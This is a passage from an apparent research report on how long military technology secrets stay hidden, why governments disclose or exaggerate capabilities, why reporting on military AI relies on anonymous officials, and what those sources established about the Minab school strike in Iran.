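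Ellis explains GCHQ's long delay by saying that cryptographers normally reveal a secret only when keeping it clearly brings no further benefit. LinuxSecurity's *GCHQ's Role In Advancing Public Key Cryptography For Online Security* gives another explanation, that GCHQ didn't want to reveal how closely it was working with the American National Security Agency (NSA). If so, the delay had little to do with the mathematics. Even official disclosure didn't settle who did what. The NSA's 2021 tribute, *Clifford Cocks, James Ellis, and Malcolm Williamson*, credits Ellis with the factoring method that Ellis himself credits to Cocks.

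### A longer lead, and some less certain ones

GCHQ's short lead wasn't typical of the period. In 1977 the US government adopted an IBM cipher as the Data Encryption Standard (DES). IBM published the cipher but not the reasons for its design, and many people suspected a hidden weakness. Coppersmith, a member of the IBM team, gave the company's explanation in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994). The team had known about a powerful attack called differential cryptanalysis by 1974 and had designed DES to resist it. After talks with the NSA, IBM kept its reasons secret because publishing them would have revealed the attack and weakened America's advantage in cryptography.

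In this attack, the codebreaker encrypts pairs of messages that differ in a known way. DES mixes in the key by flipping the same bits in both messages, so the difference between them doesn't depend on the key. The codebreaker can then follow the difference through the cipher's 16 rounds without knowing the key. In each round the messages pass through small look-up tables called S-boxes, which turn a given input difference into some output differences more often than others. With enough pairs, the codebreaker can use that bias to work out the key. IBM defended against this by choosing S-boxes in which, for any given input difference, no more than 8 of the 32 possible pairs produce the same output difference.

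Biham and Shamir (1990), in *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*, published the attack sixteen years after IBM knew of it. They could break an eight-round version of DES in a few minutes on a personal computer. They could also break versions with up to fifteen rounds faster than by trying every key, but the full cipher has sixteen. According to Coppersmith, their later attack on the full cipher required about 160 trillion messages chosen by the attacker, which made it infeasible.

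The sixteen-year lead is fairly secure as a minimum, even though Coppersmith wanted to clear DES of suspicion and so had a motive to say that IBM had known of the attack all along. The S-boxes had been in print since 1977, and outside researchers had worked out several of the design rules for themselves. DES also resisted the attack, which would have been very unlikely if its designers hadn't known about it. The NSA may have known of the attack for even longer.

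The F-117's lead is less certain because the seven years in the table rest on a CIA forecast, though one informed by good spies. In *Selective Disclosure* (2020), Thomas Mahnken, a former Pentagon planner who runs a defence think tank, cites the agency's 1984 analysis. The CIA felt certain that the Soviet Union had no stealth programme in the 1970s and thought that it probably wouldn't deploy stealth technology until the 1990s.

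How long the aircraft stayed hidden also depends on what counts as knowing about it. *Aviation Week* reported in June 1975 that the Pentagon was funding work on a plane that could evade radar. Defence Secretary Harold Brown announced the technology in August 1980, and the Pentagon unveiled the aircraft in November 1988. Between those two announcements, a toy company sold a model "F-19 Stealth Fighter" that looked little like the real thing. The Soviet Union knew almost from the start that the research existed, but lacked the details it needed to respond.

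Researchers discovered Stuxnet, which attacked equipment at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant, in July 2010. For some time, the earliest version they knew of was from 2009. Then McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, in *Stuxnet 0.5*, analysed a copy that someone had submitted to a malware-scanning service in November 2007. Its operators had registered its control servers in November 2005. The team could not tell whether this version did any damage, so the 2007 submission shows only that Stuxnet existed by then.

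### Why the table misleads

The average of the five lags, about 17 years, is a poor guide to how long secret military AI will stay hidden, mainly because the table can include only secrets that have come out. Suppose a government starts ten secret programmes in 1980, and they become public after 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 50 years. The true average lag is 27.5 years, but a table compiled in 2000 would include only the four programmes already public, whose average is 12.5 years. The problem is worse for AI because no military chatbot from 2023 can yet have a known lag of more than three years. Any table of recent AI secrets will therefore show short lags, however long the true ones turn out to be.

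A discovery in 2026 shows how much a table like this can miss. SentinelLABS's *fast16* (2026), from a security company's research team, describes a sabotage tool built in 2005. It spread across a network and altered programs for high-precision engineering calculations, so that every infected machine produced the same wrong answers. The name "fast16" had surfaced in 2017, in leaked NSA files listing software that operators should leave alone on a target's computer. The note beside it read "Nothing to see here – carry on". A copy had been on VirusTotal, a public malware-scanning site, for nearly a decade, and almost no scanner flagged it.

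Schneier (2026), in *Fast16 Malware*, calls fast16 almost certainly state-sponsored and probably American, and says that its makers used it against Iran. SentinelLABS is more cautious about the target. One of the programs that fast16 probably altered appears in public reporting on Iran's suspected nuclear weapons research, but the team could not identify all of them. Replacing Stuxnet with fast16 would raise the lag in the table's cyber row from 3 years to 21. SentinelLABS has since used the investigation to test whether AI models can do this kind of analysis on their own. If they can, more old secrets may come out. Schneier also noted after GCHQ's announcement that outsiders did not know whether the NSA had invented public-key cryptography even earlier, so the table's starting date may be wrong even for its best-documented case.

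The table also favours successes. A government has good reason to celebrate GCHQ's mathematicians, and much less reason to publicise a secret team that built something worse than a university had at the time. Negative leads, where secret work was behind public work, are therefore probably much more common than the table suggests. Some failures do become known. In the 1860s the French army developed an early machine gun, the mitrailleuse, in such secrecy that it had little chance to work out how to use it, and the gun made almost no difference in the Franco-Prussian War.

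Most of these secrets also come from fields where governments led industry. Few people outside intelligence agencies worked on cryptography when Ellis had his idea, and there was no private market for stealth bombers. In AI, companies build the most capable models and compete publicly for customers and researchers. GCHQ's lead disappeared once a handful of academics took up the problem, and far more people work on AI. The closest parallel to AI is probably DES, where a company kept the secret at least partly for the government's sake.

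These biases affect different columns, so they don't cancel out. Missing secrets make the lags look too short, while the bias towards successes and the choice of fields make the leads look too long for AI. Despite these biases, the history of public-key cryptography shows that a long lag can go with a short lead, although one case can't show how often that happens.

### When states reveal what they have

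The lag also depends on when a government chooses to reveal a technology. Keeping a weapon secret has a drawback, since it can't deter anyone who doesn't know about it. Even so, the Soviet Union built Perimetr, a real version of the Doomsday Machine from *Dr. Strangelove*, and told nobody for some time.

Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, studied "clandestine capabilities", which lose much of their value if the enemy learns of them and takes countermeasures. They argue that in a long peacetime rivalry, a state may gain more from impressing its rival now than from surprising it in a war that may never come. They therefore consider most earlier scholars' view, that states have little reason to reveal such capabilities, too simple for these rivalries. They find that states are more likely to signal a secret capability when it can potentially be duplicated and the rival's ability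 to respond with countermeasures is in doubt.

The condition about duplication makes most sense if it refers to whether the state that owns the capability can duplicate it. If the Navy has two ways to find a submarine, it can reveal one and still have the other, but revealing its only method could leave it with none. The condition about countermeasures is more obvious, because a state risks little by revealing a capability that its rival can't easily counter.

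The main case in the article that Holmes (2020) reviews in *Article Review 145* is America's effort to track Soviet missile submarines. Holmes recounts that the submarines at first had to sail fairly close to the American coast because their missiles had a short range. Later, with longer-range missiles and better Western tracking, they stayed in protected waters near home. Both sides had to keep reconsidering what to hide. Holmes, who teaches at the Naval War College, found the argument compelling but objected that a navy can reveal part of a capability and hide the rest. For example, it can show that it can sink ships from a great distance without revealing how the missile finds them.

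In *Correspondence* (2020), an exchange that also included Green and Long, David Allison and Stephen Herzog raised another difficulty, the risk of technological diffusion, in which a revealed capability spreads to others. This differs from the risk of countermeasures because a rival that can build a weapon, rather than only block it, can use it against its inventor. The Soviet Tu-160 bomber, for example, owed something to the American B-1, which the United States had developed in the open. Even a hint may be enough. Ellis needed only an impractical idea in an old telephone report to see that something everyone thought impossible could be done.

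Mahnken's criteria for disclosure overlap with Green and Long's conditions. He asks how quickly and cheaply a rival could counter the capability, and whether its owner has a successor ready. He also asks how much the rival cares and how its bureaucracy will react. Codebreaking and electronic warfare techniques have been among the best-protected secrets because an enemy can counter them quickly.

But his account of stealth shows that officials had other motives too. Brown made his announcement during the 1980 election campaign, partly to deflect criticism of President Carter's decision to cancel the B-1. The programme was also about to need more money than the Pentagon could easily hide. The Reagan administration, which had accused Carter of playing politics with the secret, waited until just after the 1988 election to unveil the F-117. Two years earlier, the Air Force had released a fact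 sheet with the B-2 bomber's overall cost because members of Congress suspected that secrecy was shielding the programme from scrutiny. Green and Long's conditions may explain whether a state can reveal something without losing too much, but elections and budgets seem to explain much of the timing.

States sometimes reveal capabilities in a crisis. Jensen, in *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, writes that this can make sense as a substitute for military action, to make brinkmanship less risky, or to compensate for weakness on the battlefield. Mahnken is more sceptical and thinks disclosure works better in peacetime. In 1986 the United States considered using the still-secret F-117 against Libya, but the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, was reluctant to reveal it.

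### What this implies for AI software

A military that reveals one AI model can often replace it with a better one within months, so it loses relatively little if an enemy learns to fool the old one. By Green and Long's logic, this ease of replacement favours disclosure. Whether an enemy can respond depends on what the software does.

The Maven Smart System is fairly safe to reveal. An enemy who learns that American officers now plan strikes faster can hide better or attack the computers, but it would want to do both anyway. Disclosing details about image recognition is riskier because an enemy can exploit known weaknesses, so a military would probably admit that it has the system but hide its error rates. Tools for breaking into computers are the most sensitive to disclosure, since a defender who learns about a flaw can repair it. SentinelLABS points out that anyone who repeated the calculations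 on a separate, uninfected system would have defeated fast16, which worked by corrupting calculations. It therefore depended on secrecy, and it stayed secret for about two decades.

The spread of technology to rivals is also a bigger worry for AI than for aircraft. A rival that obtained pieces of an F-117 would still need factories and years of work to build one, but anyone who obtains a trained model's files can copy them almost at once. Governments will therefore probably disclose that a system exists but guard the model itself and how they trained it.

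If this reasoning is right, the public record should have plenty of names, purposes and user numbers, few error rates, and very little about AI for cyber operations. The official records on Maven fit that pattern, but they support it only weakly, because they would look much the same if Palantir simply wanted customers and the Pentagon wanted money from Congress.

### Announcements that exaggerate

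Governments can also appear to have capabilities that they don't. In 1955 the Soviet Air Force flew its few M-4 bombers over a parade in a way that made the fleet look much larger. The United States tried something subtler in the 1980s, when it was testing whether an interceptor could hit a ballistic missile's warhead in flight. Mahnken, citing a report by Congress's auditors, says that the testers planned to blow up the target if the interceptor came close enough, so that a near miss would look like a hit. The first three interceptors didn't come close enough. For the fourth test, in June 1984, the testers removed the explosives but illuminated the target to help the interceptor's infrared sensors find it. The interceptor hit the target and officials announced a success, but the illumination had made the test easier than it looked.

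Mahnken thinks American technology strongly impressed Soviet leaders, and he quotes a Soviet ambassador who said they took Reagan's plans for missile defence as a real threat. The ambassador's remark is about the plans in general, so it doesn't show that the test fooled anyone. The Pentagon gave up the deception, partly because the Soviet Union might have found out and stopped believing in American technological superiority.

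Even so, Mahnken, a former Pentagon planner, recommends that the United States sometimes hint at a capability that "doesn't yet exist (or may not exist at all)" to complicate an enemy's planning. He separately names autonomy as an area where revealing unexpected progress might push rivals into spending money. His advice is a reason to read official announcements with caution, but it doesn't show that any particular claim about military AI is a bluff.

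*On optimism about new military technologies*, in the *Texas National Security Review*, describes how American programme managers who need money exaggerate what their projects will achieve, and how rivalry between the armed services makes this worse. As a result, planners overestimate what a technology will do in the short term and underestimate its long-term effects. *The Perils of Overhyping Artificial Intelligence* (Ciocca, Horowitz and Kahn, 2021) describes an earlier case in AI, a ten-year, $1 billion military programme that began in 1983 to build machine intelligence. Computer scientists called it unrealistic from the start, and its failure helped to put the Pentagon off large AI investments for years.

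A 2026 essay in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, calls the current version "AI peacocking". It argues that states loudly advertise their adoption of military AI, companies add their own marketing, and the resulting fear of falling behind then justifies buying more. Its main example is the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026. The Department of War's *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance* promised to make the United States "the world's undisputed AI-enabled fighting force" and to extend its lead in "military AI deployment", which refers to how much AI the forces use rather than how good it is.

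The essay is less convincing when it says AI has yet to deliver on its promises, because commercial models improved a great deal during 2026. But its point about announcements doesn't depend on that claim, since the Pentagon could be exaggerating what its own systems do even if the underlying technology is excellent.

People can also see a display of capability in something presented as research. The Chinese security company Antiy responded to the fast16 findings with *A “Psychological Warfare” to Show Off Cyber Capabilities*, which treats their publication as a way of advertising American power. SentinelLABS gives a more ordinary explanation. It says its researchers found the file while searching old malware collections for an unusual programming language.

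American analysts have the same problem with China. Its army hid new weapons for many years and then began to show them off, displaying new missiles at parades in 2015 and 2019. That change of policy would have raised a count of Chinese announcements even if the weapons were improving no faster. Mahnken warns that some Chinese and Russian capabilities may be "too good to be true", and that the United States could waste money defending against them.

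## Why does reporting rely on anonymous and former officials?

Official records contain little about how well military AI works, and official announcements may exaggerate its performance, so reporters look for people who have used or managed the systems. Nearly all of these people have signed nondisclosure agreements. Some talk anyway, some wait until they have left office, and some talk because their superiors want them to, but a news report may call any of them "a US official".

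### The promise and the law

American officials sign a nondisclosure agreement to see classified information. It binds them for life unless the government releases them in writing, and the government can claim any money they make by breaking it. People who work with compartmented intelligence also agree to prepublication review, in which officials read a manuscript and mark what the author must remove. This duty continues after they leave the job, so a retired analyst who writes a memoir, or even a spy novel, may still have to submit it.

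The Supreme Court upheld the CIA's prepublication review requirement in *Snepp v. United States* (1980). Frank Snepp, who had worked for the CIA in Saigon, published a critical book about the American evacuation in 1977 without submitting it to the agency, as he had promised to do. The government conceded, for the purposes of the case, that the book contained no classified information. The Court still ruled against Snepp, by six votes to three and without hearing oral argument, and made him hand over his earnings from the book. Under the ruling, former officials who skip a required review can lose what they earn from a publication even if it reveals nothing classified. The dissenters objected that this restrained a citizen's right to criticise the government.

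Disclosing actual secrets can lead to prosecution. Under the Espionage Act of 1917, it is a crime to wilfully pass national defence information to a person not entitled to have it, with reason to believe it could harm the United States or help a foreign country. The Act is older than the modern classification system and doesn't refer to classification levels. Courts have generally not let defendants argue that the public benefited from the disclosure. Each count carries up to ten years in prison, and prosecutors have ten years to bring a charge.

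Prosecutors took the full ten years to charge James Comey, the former FBI director. According to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Former FBI director charged with leaking defense information* (2026), they charged him on 5 October 2026, and his lawyers say both counts concern an alleged disclosure by somebody else to a reporter on 5 October 2016. Comey had been out of government for nine years, and two earlier investigations had ended without charges. He denies wrongdoing.

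The case may fail. Prosecutors filed it without a grand jury, and whether that stopped the statute of limitations from running is an "open legal question", according to Law360's *DOJ's New Comey Case May Get Stuck In Procedural Weeds*. At a hearing on 30 October, the judge questioned the defence's attempt to have the case dismissed, while the Justice Department raised possible later conduct that could allow it to continue (Deese, 2026, *Judge grills Comey lawyers on dismissal bid*). Even if the case fails, a former official thinking of calling a reporter now knows that the risk of prosecution can last a decade.

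### What leaving office changes

Serving officials have more to lose than former ones by talking to reporters. Lieutenant General Brett Sylvia ran strategy, plans and policy for the Joint Staff until Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth fired him in October 2026. According to an internal Pentagon report described in *Fired general accused of being source for Wall Street Journal, NYT* (Caputo, 2026), Sylvia failed four polygraph tests and then admitted in videotaped interviews to talking to reporters. He allegedly briefed one of them on aid to Ukraine from notes he had taken on a secret document. The Pentagon has referred the matter to the Justice Department, and Sylvia may also face a court-martial. Prosecutors had not charged him when the article appeared, and Caputo could not reach him for comment.

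Leaving office removes some of these risks but not the worst one.

| Risk | Serving official | Former official |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissal | Yes | No |
| Polygraph test | Yes | Only if a new job requires one |
| Loss of clearance | Yes | Yes, but it matters only to people who still need one |
| Loss of earnings from unreviewed writing | Yes | Yes |
| Prosecution | Yes | Yes |

A clearance matters to former officials because many go to work for contractors, consultancies or AI companies that need cleared staff. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the clearances of about fifty former intelligence officials who had signed their names to a public letter during the 2020 election campaign. They had submitted the letter to the CIA for prepublication review, but following the rules did not protect them. That gives other former officials a reason to speak privately.

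Sources also have practical reasons to stay anonymous. A named source can expose former colleagues, because investigators will ask whom the source has been meeting. Some former officials hope to return to government, and retired career officers who draw military pay remain subject to military law. Prepublication review can take months, and a short, unattributed phone call avoids that delay.

A request for anonymity is poor evidence that a source is revealing a secret. A former programme manager can lawfully say that a piece of software was slow and disliked, but may still want anonymity because the software's maker could be a future employer.

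### Disclosures with permission

Governments also give reporters classified information on purpose. In these authorised disclosures, the information stays classified. The NSA told Congress in December 2013 that at least three such disclosures had occurred that year, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Disclosing Classified Info to the Press*. The topics included how the agency used metadata (records of who contacted whom and when) to locate terrorists, and how it helped to find hostages. The reporters signed nondisclosure agreements.

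The NSA told Congress why it had briefed reporters. In one case, officials wanted to correct a reporter's "inaccurate understandings". In another, they hoped to limit or prevent reporting that might cause the agency to lose a capability. A reporter who accepts this second kind of briefing may know more than the article contains, and readers have no way to tell.

The legal basis for these briefings seems thin. The NSA cited the executive order on classification, but the Federation of American Scientists points out that the order doesn't mention the press and lets agencies disclose secrets to ineligible people only in emergencies. The Federation is less worried about legality than about officials disclosing secrets selectively to manipulate public opinion.

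A government can also declassify information and simply publish it. President Biden's White House did this systematically after American intelligence concluded in 2021 that Russia was preparing to invade Ukraine. Calabresi (2024), in *Inside the White House Program to Share America’s Secrets*, describes the procedure:

1. White House staff, about once a week, saw intelligence that they wanted to release, and asked the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, for approval. He agreed about two-thirds of the time.
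2. The request went to a small office under the Director of National Intelligence, on a form that recorded the source of the intelligence, the proposed wording and the justification.
3. That office worked out wording with the agency that had produced the secret, mainly to hide how it had obtained the information.
4. The White House combined the result with satellite photographs and other public material, then gave it to one reporter or briefed many.

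In September 2023, the whole process took two days when Serbia massed troops near Kosovo. The White House declassified details of the build-up, European governments added diplomatic pressure, and the troops were pulling back within days. Officials also publicised North Korea's arming of Russia but could not stop it. Early warnings about Ukraine did not prevent the invasion, although a White House spokesman thought they had delayed it by at least a week.

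The programme used only assessments in which the agencies had high confidence, because officials remembered the false claims about Iraq's weapons in 2003. That is a reason to believe what they released, but they selected it for a purpose. American agencies write an estimated 50,000 classified reports a year, so one release a week would draw on about a thousandth of them. True statements selected this way can still leave a false impression, and a former CIA official told Calabresi that the practice would be "very dangerous" in the wrong hands.

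### Why officials tolerate leaks

Most disclosures have no such paperwork. In *The Leaky Leviathan* (2013), David Pozen, a law professor at Columbia University, asked why a government that constantly condemns leaks had prosecuted only about a dozen people for leaking to the press in nearly a century. Pozen thought the usual explanations, that leakers are hard to catch and that trials expose more secrets, were incomplete because the government also rarely used milder penalties that need no trial.

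His own explanation is that leaking serves the people in charge. Senior officials like to plant stories, which means releasing information anonymously through the press. A planted story works best if readers can't be sure it was planted. If the government caught and punished every unauthorised source, every remaining anonymous story would be an official one, and foreign governments would read it as a press release. Tolerating some real leaks keeps officials' planted stories believable.

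Pozen also described a large category between leaks and plants, which he called "pleaks". For example, a deputy secretary might tell a reporter about a new programme without asking anyone's permission, but reasonably expect the boss to be pleased. It would be hard for anyone, possibly including the deputy secretary, to say whether this is a leak or a plant. Leaks also make Congress and the public more willing to accept heavy classification, because both expect the most important abuses to come out eventually.

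The theory is hard to test because it concerns the system as a whole and doesn't require anyone to have planned it. Readers can still use it as a reminder that an unnamed official is not necessarily defying the government.

### What sources want

Policy fights produce many leaks. In September 2009 *The Washington Post* published a confidential assessment by General Stanley McChrystal, the American commander in Afghanistan, which warned of failure without more troops. President Obama was still deciding whether to send them, and the leak made it harder for him to refuse.

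Some officials also leak to influence budgets. In 1984 Samuel Loring Morison, a Navy intelligence analyst, gave a British defence magazine genuine secret satellite photographs of a Soviet aircraft carrier under construction. He reportedly said that Americans would spend more on defence if they knew what the Soviets were doing. He also had a personal motive, since he worked part-time for the magazine's publisher and wanted a full-time job there. A jury convicted him under the Espionage Act.

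General David Petraeus lent notebooks full of classified material to the writer of an admiring biography of him. Concern for his reputation seems the most likely reason. He pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour in 2015 and got probation. Daniel Hale, a former Air Force analyst, gave a reporter documents about drone strikes. He said he acted out of conscience over the killing of civilians, and a judge sentenced him to 45 months in prison in 2021.

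Commercial interest is harder to spot, because it may come later. Nicolas Chaillan resigned as the Air Force's first chief software officer in September 2021 and told the *Financial Times* the next month that the United States had already lost the AI race with China. He went on to found Ask Sage, a company that sells generative AI to government agencies. Chaillan spoke under his own name, so readers could follow what he did next and allow for it. They can't do that with "a former senior defence official" who has joined an AI company. (He may also have founded the company because he believed what he had said.)

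Some people leak for reasons unrelated to policy. Ian Brinksman, a contractor who worked for the CIA, is accused of passing information from secret reports to a journalist he was dating. The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *CIA contractor charged with leaking classified reports to journalist* (2026) cites an email in which he told a friend how fulfilling he found it to help with the journalist's new publication.

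A source's motives are a fair guide to what they will leave out, even when their claims are true. For example, an official who wants a bigger AI budget will readily describe China's progress but may say little about its failures.

### The Pentagon and the press, 2025 and 2026

In September 2025 the Pentagon issued new rules for its press corps, which took effect in October. Reporters had to sign an acknowledgement that they could lose their passes for soliciting unauthorised information, including some unclassified information. *US appeals court keeps in place Pentagon's escort policy for journalists* (Singh, 2026) reports that only one of the 56 outlets in the Pentagon Press Association agreed to sign. The rest handed in their passes. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *New York Times v. Department of Defense* reports that one of their replacements, the chief executive of a pillow company,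 promised to make the administration "proud".

*The New York Times* sued in December. On 20 March 2026 Judge Paul Friedman ruled that the policy violated the First Amendment by discriminating against reporters for their viewpoint, and the Fifth by being too vague for reporters to know which questions were safe to ask. Three days later the Pentagon issued a revised version. The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Pentagon responds to court ruling with new press access restrictions* (2026) reports that the revision replaced "solicitation" with "intentional inducement of unauthorized disclosure", moved reporters to an annex, and required them to have an escort in the main building. On 9 April Friedman ruled that the revised policy violated his earlier order.

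The appeals court has twice sided with the Pentagon on escorts. On 27 April it let the department keep requiring them for the time being, finding that they further "important national security interests", as quoted in the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Federal judge* (2026). The *Times* brought a second lawsuit in May, and Friedman blocked the escort rule again in June. On 16 July the appeals court paused that decision too, by two votes to one. Singh's report for Reuters says the court "overturned" Friedman, but Law360's *Split DC Circ. Halts Block Of DOD Escort Rule* more accurately says it paused a preliminary injunction. The court thought the Pentagon was likely to win its argument that a general escort rule isn't retaliation against the *Times*. The rule stays in force during the full appeal, which the court has put on a fast schedule.

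Investigators have also pursued reporters' sources through the reporters themselves. In April 2025 the Justice Department dropped a Biden-era policy that had protected journalists' phone records from secret seizure. In January 2026 FBI agents searched the home of Hannah Natanson, a *Washington Post* reporter, and took her devices, as part of an inquiry into a Pentagon contractor accused of taking classified material home. By June the department had issued grand jury subpoenas to reporters at the *Post* and *The Wall Street Journal* and then withdrawn them, without saying why, according to Durkin Richer and Tucker (2026), in *Justice Department withdraws subpoenas that sought reporters' grand jury testimony, sources say*. (Their own sources for the withdrawal asked for anonymity.)

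On 10 July the department tried again, subpoenaing *New York Times* journalists two days after a story about security worries over the president's new aircraft. At a hearing on 23 July, described in NPR's *Justice Dept. drops 'New York Times' subpoenas under pressure from judge* (2026), Judge Arun Subramanian asked how subpoenas issued so soon could be a last resort, as the department's own policy requires. Prosecutors also admitted they had mistakenly sought the phone records of one reporter's mother and two reporters' spouses. They withdrew the subpoenas after the judge said he would otherwise cancel them, but the leak investigation continues.

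On 13 July, Hegseth announced a joint task force with the Justice Department to find and prosecute leakers. He also gave the Pentagon's general counsel the power to demand records and support from the whole department for these investigations (Shakil, 2026, *US creates task force to prosecute leaks to news media, Hegseth says*).

The government says these measures protect secrets on which lives depend and are aimed at officials, not the press. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, told reporters, including Durkin Richer and Tucker, that "reporters are not our targets" and that he had a duty to make sure people entrusted with secrets kept them. He admitted there was tension between the two. The argument has some force, because the officials did sign the agreements and a source can't always judge what a disclosure will give away. It is weaker as a defence of rules that also covered unclassified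 information.

Private lawsuits can also threaten a source's anonymity. Yanping Chen, a scientist, is suing the government over leaks about an FBI investigation of her, and wants the journalist Catherine Herridge to name her sources. A judge fined Herridge $800 a day for refusing, but the fines have been on hold since August while she asks the Supreme Court to hear the case. The Court could decide as early as December 2026 whether to hear it, according to *Journalists Could Be Forced to Out Their Sources*, an opinion piece by a press freedom advocate (Stern, 2026).

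### Who is left to talk

The case against Brinksman shows how an agency can identify a source without a reporter's help. The FBI says at least five articles matched secret reports that Brinksman had opened outside his own work. It compared the agency's database logs with records of who had viewed the articles from the building. At most six people there had visited the journalist's page, and Brinksman was the only person investigators identified who had opened all five reports and read all five articles.

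This method depends on repeated leaks. Suppose that 5,000 people can open an agency's reports and that 200 of them open any given one. After one leak there are 200 suspects. After five leaks, if people chose reports at random, the chance that even one innocent employee had opened all five leaked reports would be about 1 in 2,000. In practice colleagues read the same things, so more innocent people would match, but the list of suspects still shrinks quickly. A source who talks once is therefore much safer than one who talks every month, but a reporter can check past accuracy only for the regular source.

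A programme's size also affects how risky it is to talk to reporters. More than 100,000 people use the Maven Smart System, so an anonymous source among them is hard to identify. A special access programme might have a few dozen people on its list, and any of them who described it to a reporter would take a much greater risk. Anonymous sources will therefore tell the public more about widely used systems than about small secret ones, where a large capability lead would be easiest to hide.

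Compartments also limit what an honest source can know. An officer who uses Maven to plan strikes may not know which company trained the vision model or how often it fails in tests, while an engineer who knows the failure rate may never have seen a strike. Both are discouraged from looking further because their access is logged. When either describes the military's capabilities to a reporter, part of the account is usually inference or office gossip.

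A former official's knowledge also stops growing on the day they leave. This mattered less for Clifford Cocks's encryption method, which was the same in 1997 as in 1973. An official who left the Pentagon in January 2025 was gone before it signed contracts with four leading AI companies that July, and one who left in January 2026 would remember Maven with half the users it had by September. Former officials will therefore usually understate what the systems can do now, although they can overstate it if the Pentagon has since cancelled a project or lost a supplier. News reports often give a source's former rank but not the year they left, which may be more useful for judging what they say about AI.

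It is hard to say whether the crackdown has silenced many people. Sylvia allegedly kept talking to his contact at *The Wall Street Journal* after the Pentagon had shut out the paper's reporters, and moved the conversation to a diner. Brinksman allegedly kept opening reports for months after the task force began. But investigators find only the people who weren't deterred, and an official who quietly stops returning reporters' calls leaves no public record of that decision.

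If deterrence works, it deters only unauthorised sources. Suppose that half of the anonymous officials in a year's stories have permission to speak, and that fear then silences half of the others. Two-thirds of the remaining officials would have permission, but reporters would still describe each of them as "a US official". Pozen's theory implies that the government would lose credibility as a result, though only once readers noticed.

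The escort rule makes the remaining sources harder to check. Judge J. Michelle Childs, who dissented in April, wrote that reporters can hardly verify sources or talk candidly with staff "with an escort looming over their shoulders". Even the public account of Sylvia's dismissal depends on unnamed people who shared an internal Pentagon report with Caputo, including one who said there was "no tolerance for leakers".

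## What have anonymous sources established about military AI so far?

Four stories about AI in recent wars have spread well beyond defence circles: that AI picked a school in Iran as a target, that it helped the CIA find a missing airman by his heartbeat, that an Israeli program listed people to kill, and that a chatbot played a part in the capture of a president. All four relied on anonymous sources, and all are old enough to check against later evidence. One has held up fairly well, one is almost certainly false as told, and the AI's part in the other two is still unclear.

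### The Minab school strike

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. Most of the dead were children. Counts range from an estimated 120 children to the 168 children and 14 adults reported by Iranian state media.

President Trump blamed Iran for the school strike, while many critics blamed AI. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) traces the critics' suspicion to two recent stories that were not about the school: the reported use of Anthropic's Claude in the capture of Nicolás Maduro and the company's public quarrel with the Pentagon.

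On 11 March, several news organisations reported that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible. The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) cited two American officials, and *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (Bowman, Lonsdorf and Brumfiel, 2026) cited one. The New York Times (2026) and The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* also cited anonymous sources. All these sources were describing the same inquiry, and some may have been the same people. Readers therefore can't rule out circular reporting, in which several reports look independent but trace back to one source.

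Evidence independent of the officials also supports the finding. The New York Times verified a video of a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the naval base next to the school, and the United States is the only country in the war that uses Tomahawks. The officials were also contradicting their own president, which they had little reason to do unless the finding was true.

Their explanation of the cause is harder to check. The school building had once belonged to the naval base. By 2016 a fence separated the two, and satellite images showed three public entrances, a sports field and walls painted pink and blue. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) still had the building coded as a military target. It passed that code to Central Command, whose officers used it to create the coordinates for the strike. Investigators considered whether AI models or other software were to blame, but officials told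 the newspaper that this was unlikely and that they thought it was an ordinary human mistake.

Three people close to the strike gave The Washington Post different accounts of why the building was on the list. All three may have been honest, but at most one could have had the whole explanation. One said the military had identified the building as a factory. Another knew of an arms depot in the area but couldn't say whether the missile had missed the depot or planners had mistaken the school for it. The third mentioned "some confusion" and would not elaborate.

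A week later Albergotti went further than the officials had. Citing former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, he reported that American analysts had built the target list over decades and that human reviewers had missed the changes to the building. He added that AI would probably not have made this error, because even an internet search turned up the school. He may well be right, but he was predicting the result of a check that nobody is known to have run. Software that compares old and new satellite images could have spotted the new walls, but his sources didn't know whether anyone had asked for it.

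Human error and AI may also have both contributed. A person can leave an outdated entry in a database, and software can then put that entry at the top of a list. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* raises the possibility that the Maven Smart System or a similar tool "laundered" the old label into the strike plan and made it look more reliable than it was. No official has said this happened. But the officials who thought AI was an unlikely cause have not published their reasons, and their doubt about AI's role is convenient for the Pentagon, unlike the finding of American responsibility.

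### Ignored warnings and an unseen note

Later reports gave "human error" a different meaning. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three sources told CNN in July that the Pentagon's target-development platform had carried repeated warnings that the intelligence was old and needed checking. Senior commanders reportedly bypassed the warnings for "expediency".

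The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a *Los Angeles Times* report of another failure. An analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool that wasn't connected to the official target database. That database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years late. The military reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated its entry.

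These accounts are compatible. Commanders never received the analyst's note that the building had changed, but they did receive the warnings, which could show only that nobody had checked recently. Between March and July, the story changed from staff failing to notice something to commanders choosing not to look. The later accusation is much more serious, and it rests on a few unnamed people.

The Pentagon could settle much of this by publishing its investigation. Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that Central Command received a first version in April and let only a handful of officers see the details. By early July nobody had ordered the full review of intelligence that the DIA almost always carries out after a notable strike. One of Cohen's sources said the Pentagon was "in damage control". In 2025 a DIA review had contradicted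 the president's claim that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear sites, and the agency's director later lost his job. A US official gave Cohen a more innocent explanation, saying that the strike clearly called for a thorough investigation by an independent body, which was meant to replace the usual review. The official said the investigation had been delayed since April because the failures went back years and needed further examination.

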